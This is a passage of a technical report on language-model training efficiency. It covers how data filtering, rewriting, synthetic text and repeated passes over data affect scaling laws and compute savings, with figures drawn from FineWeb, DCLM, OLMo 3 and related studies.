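| 1/2 | 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 2 |
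| 1/4 | 10²² | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 4 |
| 1/8 | 10²⁴ | 1.25 × 10²³ | 8 |
| 1/16 | 10²⁶ | 6.25 × 10²⁴ | 16 |

The first and last rows use the same new method, which is useless to a student with one chip and worth a factor of 16 to a large company. The method also makes extra compute more valuable. Starting from 10¹⁸ FLOP, 100 times the compute cuts the avoidable loss to 50% with the old method and to 44% with the new one. Compute and algorithms are therefore complements in the economic sense, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other.

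Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured trends to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that level of compute, the switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, the switch from the 2020 scaling law to Chinchilla's contributed 3.7, and all other changes together contributed 2.6. These factors multiply to about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

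The factor of 352 is shaky. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate assumes the trend holds over a further 100,000-fold increase in compute. The study also didn't vary the training text. The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, which doesn't count as progress since 2020 because GPT-3 was already a transformer.

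Mixture of experts may be a more current example. Gundlach and colleagues counted its gain as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. Their estimates of its size differ widely, with one putting it at 7 times at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP.

Magic's figures may show the same pattern. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with 3.8 times as much compute as the smaller V4 Flash, and on all seven tests Magic's multiplier is 1.7 to 1.9 times as large against Pro as against Flash. Magic's recipe may improve faster with scale than DeepSeek's, or Flash may be unusually good for its size, perhaps because it learned from a larger model. Two models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

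Small runs can also make a method look better than it is. Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones. In an earlier study, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the researchers couldn't afford to test a full mixture of experts. If growth in compute slowed, measured algorithmic progress would probably slow too, even if researchers kept working at the same pace.

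The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models that all use the same methods. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to dense transformers, over which the gain is fixed at a factor of 2.

### How companies measure their own gains

In November 2026 Davidson argued that this matters less for the efficiency gains that AI companies quote. He wanted to know whether AI systems could keep improving AI software quickly with a fixed stock of chips, and for that question a gain that depends on growing compute shouldn't count.

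He guesses that companies compare each new model with their own previous recipe. In his invented example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Based on the 2025 recipe's scaling curve, matching the 2026 model with that recipe would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP. The company divides 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ and reports a 3.3-fold gain.

To remove the effect of growing compute, the company would train the 2026 recipe with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 recipe needs 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5. The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 is modest because compute grew only threefold. The difference is much larger when comparing a 2023 transformer with an LSTM, because compute grew by many factors of ten in between.

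This seems right for a single year, but the difference compounds. Over six years, an annual factor of 3.3 recurring would multiply to about 1,370, and a factor of 2.5 to about 240. The real gap could be wider or narrower than in the example, and Davidson asks companies to publish the measurements that would show which.

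## Filtering and rewriting web text

Magic, Kimi and Meta each reported a single gain from better text and better methods combined. Developers of open datasets publish their cleaning steps, so their work shows more clearly what better text contributes. Most start with Common Crawl, where useful pages are mixed with menus, adverts, keyword lists and many copies of the same text.

### From 36 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion

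In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they turned 96 snapshots of Common Crawl into the FineWeb dataset and a much more strictly filtered subset, FineWeb-Edu.

| Step | Tokens left | Removed in this step |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction, adult-site blocklist, English only, basic quality rules | 36 trillion | |
| Removal of duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion | 44% |
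| Further rules | 15 trillion | 25% |
| Classifier for educational value | 1.3 trillion | 91% |

Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page, but it keeps too many menus and other text that isn't part of the main content, so Penedo and colleagues extracted the text again from the original HTML. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested this step using models with 1.4 billion parameters. Better extraction raised the average score on 22 tasks from 20.7 to more than 24, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

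To find near-copies, Penedo and colleagues split each page into overlapping sequences of five words and computed 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If the pages have a similarity of s, each fingerprint matches with probability s, so the chance of detecting the pair is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. This chance is 5% for a similarity of 0.5, 77% for 0.75 and more than 99.9% for 0.9.

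Removing more duplicates did not always help. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots instead of within each one, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them did little better than models trained on text with no duplicates removed. In one 2013 snapshot, the 10% of text that remained was worse than the text they had removed, with more adverts and badly formatted pages. This may be because good pages are more likely to appear in many crawls.

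The FineWeb paper next compared better and worse versions of the same web snapshot on more than 50 statistics to find thresholds that separated them. One resulting rule drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. The three new rules it adopted removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

Rules like these can't identify pages that are well formatted but have little educational value. *FLUX* (2026) notes that removing such pages usually takes a trained classifier. For FineWeb-Edu, Llama 3 70B rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model was trained to predict the ratings. Penedo and colleagues ran the small model over all 15 trillion tokens and kept pages rated 3 or higher. This took 6,000 hours on H100 chips, or about $12,000 at $2 an hour. Classifiers are usually the most expensive filters, which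 is why, according to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025), the DataComp-LM pipeline also runs its classifier last, when less text remains.

### Choosing a classifier

Li and colleagues kept 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6%, in a dataset called DCLM-Baseline. They compared several ways of filtering pages by training models on the pages that each one kept. Without any of these filters, the average benchmark score was 27.5. Filtering by PageRank, which rates pages by the links pointing to them, lowered it to 26.1. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful raised it to 28.6, and a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs raised it to 30.2.

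The examples used to train the classifier made a large difference. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 35.7 when the examples of good text came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they were instruction-style answers and popular posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use in choosing training text.

### Mixing sources

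After filtering, developers decide how much of each kind of text to use. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 did this for its open OLMo 3 models. The researchers sorted web pages into 24 topics and trained many tiny 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures. They then used regression to predict how any other mixture would do on each task, and searched for the best one. The chosen mixture contained much more science and software text than the web does. It improved 1-billion-parameter models on most of 54 tasks but made them worse on 13.

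The value of a source also depends on what is already in the mix. Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, code and similar sources. This raised the average score by 2.2 points when the web text was C4, an older and less carefully filtered dataset, and lowered it by 1.2 points when the web text was DCLM-Baseline.

### Rewriting and expert writing

A developer can also have a language model rewrite pages. Morcos (2026), in *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier*, gives the example of turning an article about a corporate takeover into true-or-false questions. The facts come from the article rather than from the rewriting model's training, so that model can be weaker than the one trained on its output. Morcos runs DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation.

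Rewriting web text costs far more than filtering it. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026) reports that Arcee AI used more than a million H100-hours to produce over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for its Trinity models. About 6.5 trillion of those tokens were rewritten web text. At $2 per H100-hour, the compute for all the synthetic tokens would cost more than $2 million.

The results depend on the kind of rewriting. Ettinger and colleagues tested five sets of rewritten text from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset. Question-and-answer pairs raised scores on one group of tasks by 1.5 points and on another by 1.9, but the other four sets, which included summaries and lists of facts, did worse than ordinary web text.

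Some skills are rare on the web in any form, so companies also pay people to write examples for post-training. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* says that OpenAI spent a lot of time and money on annotators for ChatGPT, but gives no figure. Other developers soon trained on ChatGPT's conversations and got much of the benefit without paying for the work. Expert examples may improve a model more when the base model is better. According to Morcos, Thomson Reuters' gain from the same post-training data nearly tripled when the model had first trained on text chosen for the subject.

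### What the reported savings compare

Four reports put the saving from better text at six to eight times, but they measure different things.

| Dataset or model | Parameters | Compared with | Test | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.71 billion | Matrix, another open web dataset | 33.6% on MMLU | 38 billion tokens instead of 300 billion |
| DCLM-Baseline | 7 billion | Llama 3 8B | 53 tasks, similar average | 6.6 times less compute |
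| BeyondWeb | 8 billion | raw web text | not named | 23.2 billion tokens instead of 180 billion |
| OLMo 3 | 32 billion | Qwen3 32B | reasoning tests, close on many | about 6 times fewer tokens |

The FineWeb-Edu experiment was controlled, with only the text changed. But the eightfold saving was in getting a small model to less than nine points above the 25% that random guessing gives on MMLU. When Penedo and colleagues trained on 350 billion tokens of each dataset, FineWeb-Edu beat FineWeb by 37% to 33% on MMLU and by 57% to 46% on ARC, a set of science questions. The average across all eight benchmarks rose by only about 2%.

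BeyondWeb is DatologyAI's own rewritten dataset, and the table's figures come second-hand from *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*. Raw web text is a weak baseline because no serious developer would train on it today. Ordinary filtering would achieve some of the 7.7-fold saving.

The same essay says that OLMo 3 "matches" Qwen3 32B. Ettinger and colleagues claim only that it narrows the gap, which fits the results better. The later OLMo 3.1 scored higher than Qwen3 on the 2025 AIME (78.1% to 70.9%) but lower on GPQA (57.5% to 67.3%) and on a coding test (83.3% to 90.2%). The two developers also used different post-training, and some of OLMo 3's training text was mathematics pages that Qwen3 had rewritten, so OLMo 3 benefited from some of Qwen3's training.

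Token counts exaggerate the advantage of better data here because both models are heavily overtrained. Going from 6 trillion to 36 trillion tokens lowers the loss of a 32-billion-parameter model by only about 0.02 under the corrected Chinchilla formula. A developer could get the same reduction by training a larger model with about 1.5 times OLMo 3's pretraining compute, instead of 6 times. So even if OLMo 3 matched Qwen3 exactly, that would be modest evidence for better data.

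*Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* turns these savings into a budgeting rule. If better data has a compute multiplier of m, a developer can spend up to 1 − 1/m of the old compute budget on data work and still break even, or 83% for m = 6. But m should measure the improvement over the text the developer would otherwise use. A developer that already has well-filtered text and can improve it by a factor of 1.5 breaks even at 33%, or more if several models share the dataset.

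Filtering saves more compute than it uses only if the model is large enough. By the 6ND rule, cutting 262 billion tokens from the training of a 1.71-billion-parameter model saves about 2,200 H100-hours, less than half of what the FineWeb-Edu classifier used. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the same cut would save about 90,000 H100-hours.

### Filters that fit the benchmark

A filter can raise a benchmark score by selecting text that resembles the test. FineWeb-Edu favours school subjects, which helps models on MMLU and ARC. It contains less text about business, entertainment and travel, and models trained on it predict Reddit and general web pages less well than models trained on FineWeb do. Penedo and colleagues chose the filter's threshold of 3 partly because it balanced performance on knowledge questions with performance on other benchmarks.

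DCLM-Baseline's classifier selects text that resembles answers to questions, and most of the tests consist of questions. When Li and colleagues deleted passages that overlapped with MMLU, the score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%, so the model hadn't just memorized the answers. The filter could still favour text in the style of the test. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline do less well on code and mathematics, which Li and colleagues attribute to their own focus on language understanding. The filter's gains are also uneven across benchmarks, with a compute multiplier of 10.2 on one and 1.0 on another.

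Ai2 set aside four benchmarks and didn't run them on OLMo 3 until its release. On the mathematics tests used during development, OLMo 3's base model was 2.8 points behind Qwen 2.5 32B, an earlier base model of the same size. On the mathematics test that Ai2 had set aside, the gap was 11.1 points. For coding, the gap grew from 8.6 to 18.5 points. One would expect these wider gaps if Ai2's choices of data had partly fitted the tests it used during development, though the unseen tests may differ in other ways, and Qwen's developers may have had their own favourite benchmarks.

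How well a model works in ordinary use is harder to measure than how well it does on benchmarks. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* suggests that some models score well but disappoint users partly because they fit the format of the benchmarks.

### A head start or a steeper slope

In the Chinchilla formula, the data term is B/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens. Better text could lower the constant B or raise the exponent β. Lowering B gives a fixed advantage. Halving it in the corrected formula has the same effect as using 6.7 times as many tokens, whether the run uses 10 billion tokens or 10 trillion. Raising β makes each further increase in data more effective, so the advantage grows as training runs get larger.

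A 2025 proposal adds a quality number, Q, to the Chinchilla formula to reflect the idea that D tokens of noisy text are equivalent to a smaller number of clean ones. When researchers added noise to the training text for translation and language models, the loss changed predictably with quality. But if Q only rescales the number of tokens, the formula treats better text as equivalent to more text and assumes that quality doesn't change β, the exponent on the data term.

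In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026), Ardalani, Kang and colleagues made 23 datasets from Common Crawl, 14 by filtering or removing duplicates and 9 with text rewritten by a 7-billion-parameter model. Without repeating any text, they trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on 100 million to 200 billion tokens. They measured loss on held-out web pages and 16 other collections of English text, then fitted the Chinchilla formula separately to the results for each dataset, letting every constant and exponent vary.

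The table shows their fitted values as they applied one filter after another. The last two columns give the data term these values imply.

| Training text | B | β | Data term at 10 billion tokens | Data term at 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 1,537 | 0.23 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Offensive pages removed | 643 | 0.18 | 10.2 | 2.9 |
| Garbled pages also removed | 442 | 0.171 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
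| Exact duplicates also removed | 157 | 0.156 | 4.3 | 1.5 |

(The values are far too high for an ordinary loss per token, perhaps because the fit used perplexity, so only comparisons between rows mean much.)

Each filter lowered B, which reduces the data term, but also lowered β, which increases it. At 10 billion tokens, the data term is 44% lower for the fully filtered text than for the starting text. At 10 trillion tokens it is only 6% lower, and the two would be equal at about 24 trillion. That last figure is very uncertain, since the rounding of the published exponents alone allows anything from about 3 trillion to 200 trillion.

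The parameter term's exponent, α, changed in the opposite direction, rising from 0.26 to 0.34, so extra parameters were more useful with filtered text. When parameters and tokens grow together in the best proportion, the two changes nearly cancel. The exponent for compute was between 0.10 and 0.13 for all the filtered datasets that Ardalani and colleagues plotted together, and 0.12 for the starting text. On this evidence, filtering improves results at a given amount of compute, but no filter clearly makes them improve faster as compute grows.

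Filtering changed the best way to spend additional compute. With ten times the compute, the best split is 3.0 times the parameters and 3.3 times the tokens for the starting text, but 2.0 times the parameters and 4.9 times the tokens after exact duplicates are removed. This conflicts with Bi and colleagues' finding that models should be trained on fewer tokens per parameter when the data is better, so developers probably need to measure the best ratio for their own text.

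Rewriting gave a more promising result. In this part of the study, β was 0.321 for ordinary web text and rose to 0.341 when question-and-answer versions made up a third of the text. According to the fitted data terms, 10 billion tokens of this mixture are worth 2.8 times as many tokens of ordinary text, and 10 trillion are worth 4.3 times as many. With only question-and-answer text, β fell to 0.291, and the multiplier shrinks from 2.4 to 1.3 over the same range.

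These comparisons are also a little more reliable than those for filters. The estimated unavoidable loss was almost the same for all three kinds of text, and the ranking of rewritten datasets by β was much more consistent across test collections. Still, 10 trillion tokens is 50 times more than any model in the study trained on, and a difference of 0.02 in β is small.

Morcos claims that careful selection can also change the exponent, citing a 2022 paper he co-authored. That paper tested image classification, and its result depends on choosing the examples well. Ardalani and colleagues tested common web filters, so a better selection method could still change the exponent for language models.

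### The hundredfold saving from removing duplicates

Ardalani and colleagues claim that removing exact duplicates cut the compute needed by a factor of 100, even though it removed only 17% of the text. They say that removing near-duplicates as well raised the factor to 300. But they also say that near-duplicate removal is 10 times better than exact matching, which would make the factor 1,000, so their figures aren't quite consistent.

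These savings are projections from fitted curves. The largest models in the filtering experiments had 8 billion parameters and were trained on 40 billion tokens, which took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, the paper's reference point for a modern run, used about 20,000 times as much compute.

The curve for text without exact duplicates also has an unavoidable loss, E, of only 0.05. In an appendix, Ardalani and colleagues treat any E below 0.1 as a sign that the fit has failed, because real text can't be that predictable. The standard method failed for 59% of the 299 combinations of training and test text. A corrected method reduced the failures to 3.3%, and the shifts in constants and exponents remained. This supports the finding that filters change the whole formula, but the factor of 100 remains in doubt.

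### The best filter for a larger run

Strict filtering leaves less text, which matters more as training runs grow. At 20 tokens per parameter, FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens are enough to train a 65-billion-parameter model with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a fortieth of GPT-4's estimated compute. Lowering the classifier's score threshold from 3 to 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). That would support a run with 17 times as much compute, but the added text scores lower on the classifier.

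Li and colleagues found that models scored higher on average when trained on the top 10% of pages (41.0) than on the top 15% (39.8) or 20% (38.7). They trained those models on 138 billion tokens, from a pool of raw text 57 times larger. The whole pool has 240 trillion tokens, only seven times the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4 Pro. To fill such a run without repeating anything, a developer would have to keep about 14% of the whole pool, nearly nine times the share that DCLM-Baseline keeps.

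The evidence on whether small experiments can identify the best filter is mixed. Li and colleagues compared ten methods at several model sizes. Scores for 7-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.84 with scores for 400-million-parameter models and 0.98 with scores for 3-billion-parameter models. But Ardalani and colleagues found that their fitted curves often crossed, so the best dataset for a small run was not always the best for a large one. The results are compatible because many of the crossings are in projections far beyond the sizes Li and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues also enlarged the pool in proportion to each run, so text was no scarcer for their larger models.

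Developers of larger models have started to replace the single quality cut-off with a gradual scheme that repeats better pages more often. Ettinger and colleagues tested this by choosing 250 billion tokens from a pool of 1 trillion. Using several copies of the best 5% and one copy of other good pages worked better than using the top quarter once. Their example for OLMo 3 leaves out the worst 40% of pages and includes the best 5% seven times, the maximum they allowed.

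Nvidia's Nemotron-CC keeps more of the web by treating pages differently according to their quality. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports that Nemotron-CC's developers saved text without hurting results by dropping the rule-based filters for pages that a classifier had already selected. They used a model to rewrite the weaker pages in the style of Wikipedia and turn the better ones into questions, summaries and lists of facts. The final dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them rewritten. Models trained on 1 trillion tokens from it scored 53.0% on MMLU, about the same as with DCLM-Baseline (53.4%). Models trained for the same length on a stricter selection of 1.1 trillion tokens scored 5.6 points higher than with DCLM-Baseline, but a run of 10 trillion tokens would have to go through that selection nine times.

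## Training when new text runs short

Developers can fill a large training run by repeating strictly filtered text nine times, and they will need more such methods as runs grow. Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by 0–10%.

### The stock of text

The web figure comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which also estimates how much text there is. Google's index has about 250 billion pages, with an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, Villalobos and colleagues estimate 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Closed platforms and private messages would bring the total to about 3,100 trillion, but training on them would gravely violate users' privacy, and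 no single company holds them all.

Much of the indexed web, which holds about 510 trillion tokens, isn't worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues assume that developers can use 10% to 40% of it, and that repetition can stretch the usable text three- to fivefold. Values near the middle of these ranges, 20% and fourfold, give the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens from only about 100 trillion different ones.

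A training run that follows Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter uses D tokens to train a model with D/20 parameters, which takes 6 × D²/20 FLOP. For 400 trillion tokens, this is about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 50 times GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute. Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest runs to reach this point between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, or about a year earlier if developers overtrain.

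*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier version of the forecast, in which high-quality English text would run out by 2024. The later version gives a later date, probably in part because it draws on evidence that well-filtered web text can be better than curated sources.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, estimated in late 2024 that the limit would start to constrain training at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP and that developers might raise it to 5 × 10²⁸. He guessed that at least 50 trillion of the 240 trillion raw tokens in Li and colleagues' Common Crawl pool are of some use. The table shows the arithmetic behind each figure.

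| Estimate | Different tokens | Passes | Tokens per parameter | Parameters | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, limit starts to bind | 50 trillion | 5 | 60 | 4.2 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| Nesov, limit pushed | 50 trillion | 15 | 60 | 12.5 trillion | 5.6 × 10²⁸ |
| Villalobos and colleagues | about 100 trillion | about 4 | 20 | 20 trillion | 5 × 10²⁸ |

Compute rises with the square of the number of tokens, so twice as much usable text would quadruple the limit. The ratio of 60 tokens per parameter is also uncertain. Nesov extrapolated it from experiments that Meta ran at up to 10²² FLOP. With Chinchilla's ratio of 20, his first figure would be 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

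Training runs with published token counts used far less text than this. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, while *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion, *Motif 3* (2026) 12.5 trillion and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) 8.2 trillion. OpenAI hasn't disclosed a figure for Astra. If all of Astra's estimated compute went into pretraining, it would have needed about 56 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or 97 trillion at 60. OpenAI may therefore already have repeated some text or generated more.

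Astra's estimated compute is about a sixth of the level at which Nesov expects the limit to take effect. If the compute used in the largest runs grows 4.3-fold a year, they would reach that level in about 15 months, or 21 months if half of Astra's compute went into reinforcement learning.

### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, to measure what repetition costs. In their formula, if a model reads U different tokens once and then repeats them R times, the training is worth

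D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

fresh tokens. The fitted constant R* is about 15, which gives these values:

| Passes through the text | Equivalent passes of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 64 | 15.8 |

Training on the same text four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much fresh text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes through 44 billion tokens had only 0.5% higher loss than one trained for a single pass through 178 billion. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, one pass through about 150 billion fresh tokens would give the same loss as the four passes. However many times the text is repeated, it is never worth more than fresh text 16 times as long.

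In this formula more passes never hurt, but real models eventually get worse because they overfit, meaning that they learn the particular documents instead of patterns that hold in other text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore count repeated tokens as fresh ones in the Chinchilla formula and add a penalty to the loss:

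P × R × N/U

N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token.

They tested a more flexible version against Muennighoff and colleagues' 2023 formula by training the model that each recommended for a budget of 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 2023 formula recommended 950 million parameters and 7 passes over the data, which gave a perplexity of 19.3 (lower is better). The new formula recommended 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes, which gave 17.7. A developer short of text should therefore put more of its extra compute into model size than the 2023 formula recommends.

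The number of worthwhile passes also depends on the number of training tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters and found that a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. They also found that repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones at about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. This gives roughly 5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10 at 300.

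This helps reconcile conflicting advice about large models. On a fixed body of text, a larger model has fewer distinct tokens per parameter, and the best number of passes over the text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew along with the model, the best number hardly changed. Lyu (2026) supports this with a theoretical result that larger datasets can be repeated more often, though it covers only linear regression.

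At Nesov's ratio of 60 tokens per parameter, Chai and Xiong's formula predicts that repeats lose half their value at about 7 passes. Five passes would therefore be reasonable, but 15 would be well past that point. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, 15 passes over the same text would still be worth one pass over 10 times as much new text. Without better training methods or synthetic text, at least, 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP is therefore much better supported than 5 × 10²⁸. Both formulas come from models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the ones Nesov had in mind.

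Mixtures of experts may tolerate less repetition, since each expert trains on only a fraction of the tokens and can overfit sooner. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Nvidia researcher Tramel (2026) puts the practical limit at about two passes, based on practitioners' experience. Chai and Xiong's formula gives about 13 passes for V4 Pro if N includes only active parameters and 6 if it includes all of them, so the formula isn't much help for mixtures of experts until someone tests it on them.

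The order of the repeats matters too. Finishing all the passes through one part of the text before starting the next part raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the passes out. Developers choose the number of passes separately for each source. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists these numbers for its training text, with zero for the sources its developers left out.

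### Training with little text and unlimited compute

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get with only 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. They first tuned the number of passes over the text and the model's size in the ordinary way. The best loss was 3.75, and beyond a certain size, larger models did worse.

They then increased weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so discourages memorization. The largest models needed more than 30 times the usual amount. With that change, loss kept falling as the models grew. Finally, they trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling.

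| Method | Loss | Text the ordinary method would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.3 times as much |
| Ensembles, unlimited size and number of models | 3.17 | 5.2 times as much |

The last two rows are limits estimated from fitted curves. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as a model trained in the ordinary way on 3.75 times as much text. If each model made 16 passes over the text, as their rule for ensembles implies, training took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 11,000 times the compute Chinchilla's rule gives for 200 million tokens.

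No leading company could multiply its compute by that much, but increasing weight decay alone takes almost no extra compute. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to ten times the usual value reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%. The limits on repetition that Chai and Xiong measured therefore depend partly on the training recipe.

Ensembles also take a lot of compute to run, because every model has to process every token. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models to generate new text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best ordinary model of its size.

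In an experiment closer to what companies do, researchers continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. The standard settings gave an average of 30.6% on three tests, and smaller batches with repeated passes raised that to 35.8%. An ensemble of eight such models scored 40.6%, slightly more than the 39.2% from one model trained in the standard way on all 73 billion tokens in the collection. The ensemble needed far less data, which is useful for a subject with little text, but serving eight models instead of one would be costly.

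### The Phi models

A developer can also have a model write entirely new training text. Microsoft tried this in 2023 with Phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on about 7 billion tokens, including synthetic textbooks and exercises. Phi-1 scored 50.6% on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. Tramel says this score rivalled those of models ten times its size.

The test suited the training text well because programming exercises also ask for short pieces of code. A general-purpose model has to know far more, and a developer writing textbooks for it would first have to list everything they should cover. Tramel argues that this list is endless. Synthetic textbooks also leave out things that users expect a model to know but nobody thinks to list, while the web already covers a huge number of obscure subjects.

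Later Phi models mixed synthetic text with web text. Phi-2 had 2.7 billion parameters and trained on about 250 billion tokens of synthetic and filtered web text. Phi-4 had 14 billion parameters, and about 40% of its training text (some 400 billion tokens) was synthetic. It beat GPT-4o on science questions (GPQA) and a mathematics test, which is impressive for its size, but these tests barely measure knowledge of obscure facts. Cosmopedia, an attempt by others to reproduce the Phi approach, contained only 25 billion tokens.

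### Rewriting at the scale of trillions of tokens

Rewriting existing pages doesn't require a list of subjects, and many copies of a small model can do it in parallel. According to Tramel, early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter rewriting model showed that 85 billion tokens of rewritten text could be as useful for training as 300 billion tokens of ordinary web text. He says the synthetic text for Qwen3 and BeyondWeb runs to trillions of tokens.

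Other developers now build on such collections. About 70% of Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens came from Nvidia's Nemotron data, which includes a lot of rewritten text. The developers of A.X K2 used stronger open models to generate new synthetic data and greatly increased the share of text about software engineering and tool use.

Rewriting text is also an alternative to repeating it. Moonshot compared training on ten rewritings of the same text, each used once, with training on one rewriting used ten times. The ten rewritings worked at least as well, according to Tramel. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports a larger difference. A 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on new text generated from a small real collection scored 4.1 points higher than one trained only by repeating the collection. It still led by 3.7 points after both models had the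 same fine-tuning.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) reused the same 200 million tokens and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each document up to 32 times. This lowered a 300-million-parameter model's loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, the same improvement as training on 1.48 times as much real text. Going beyond 32 versions brought little further gain.

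Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the factor to 1.64, and inserting explanations that connect each part of a document to the next raised it to 1.80. The advantage over plain rewriting grew with the amount of generated text.

Some of this gain may have come from Llama, which had trained on about 15 trillion tokens and could pass on information that wasn't in the 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues think this isn't the whole explanation, partly because models in earlier work improved by rewriting their own training text. They couldn't test this directly because a model trained on so little text can't follow instructions to rewrite it.

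### When training on model output makes models worse

Synthetic text can improve a model, but researchers also warn that training on it can cause "model collapse". The best-known evidence is a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues, which Tramel discusses. They trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, with the new output replacing the earlier text. The output became more uniform, and rare content disappeared.

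Rare facts can disappear when each model trains only on text written by the previous one. Suppose a fact appears in one of 10,000 documents, and each model writes 10,000 new ones, each as likely to contain the fact as a random document from that model's own training text. There is a 37% chance that none of the first model's documents contains the fact, and then no later model can learn it. After five generations, the chance that it has vanished is 73%. Common facts are much safer because they appear in many documents.

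If developers keep the original documents in the training data, the facts in them can't be lost. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, whom Tramel also cites, found that mixing real text with synthetic text prevents model collapse. In 2025, Kim and colleagues trained a new 300-million-parameter model on real text plus the output of another model of the same size. It reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained only on the real text. They suggest that this works like a small ensemble, because the new model combines what its teacher learned with what it learns from a different random start.

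The kind of synthetic text also matters. Tramel cites a study by Kang and colleagues of more than 1,000 models. Rewritten web pages did no harm, but textbook-style text did harm when it made up a large share of the mix. Training only on synthetic text was no better than training on Common Crawl. Models learned 5 to 10 times faster on a mix of one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary web text.

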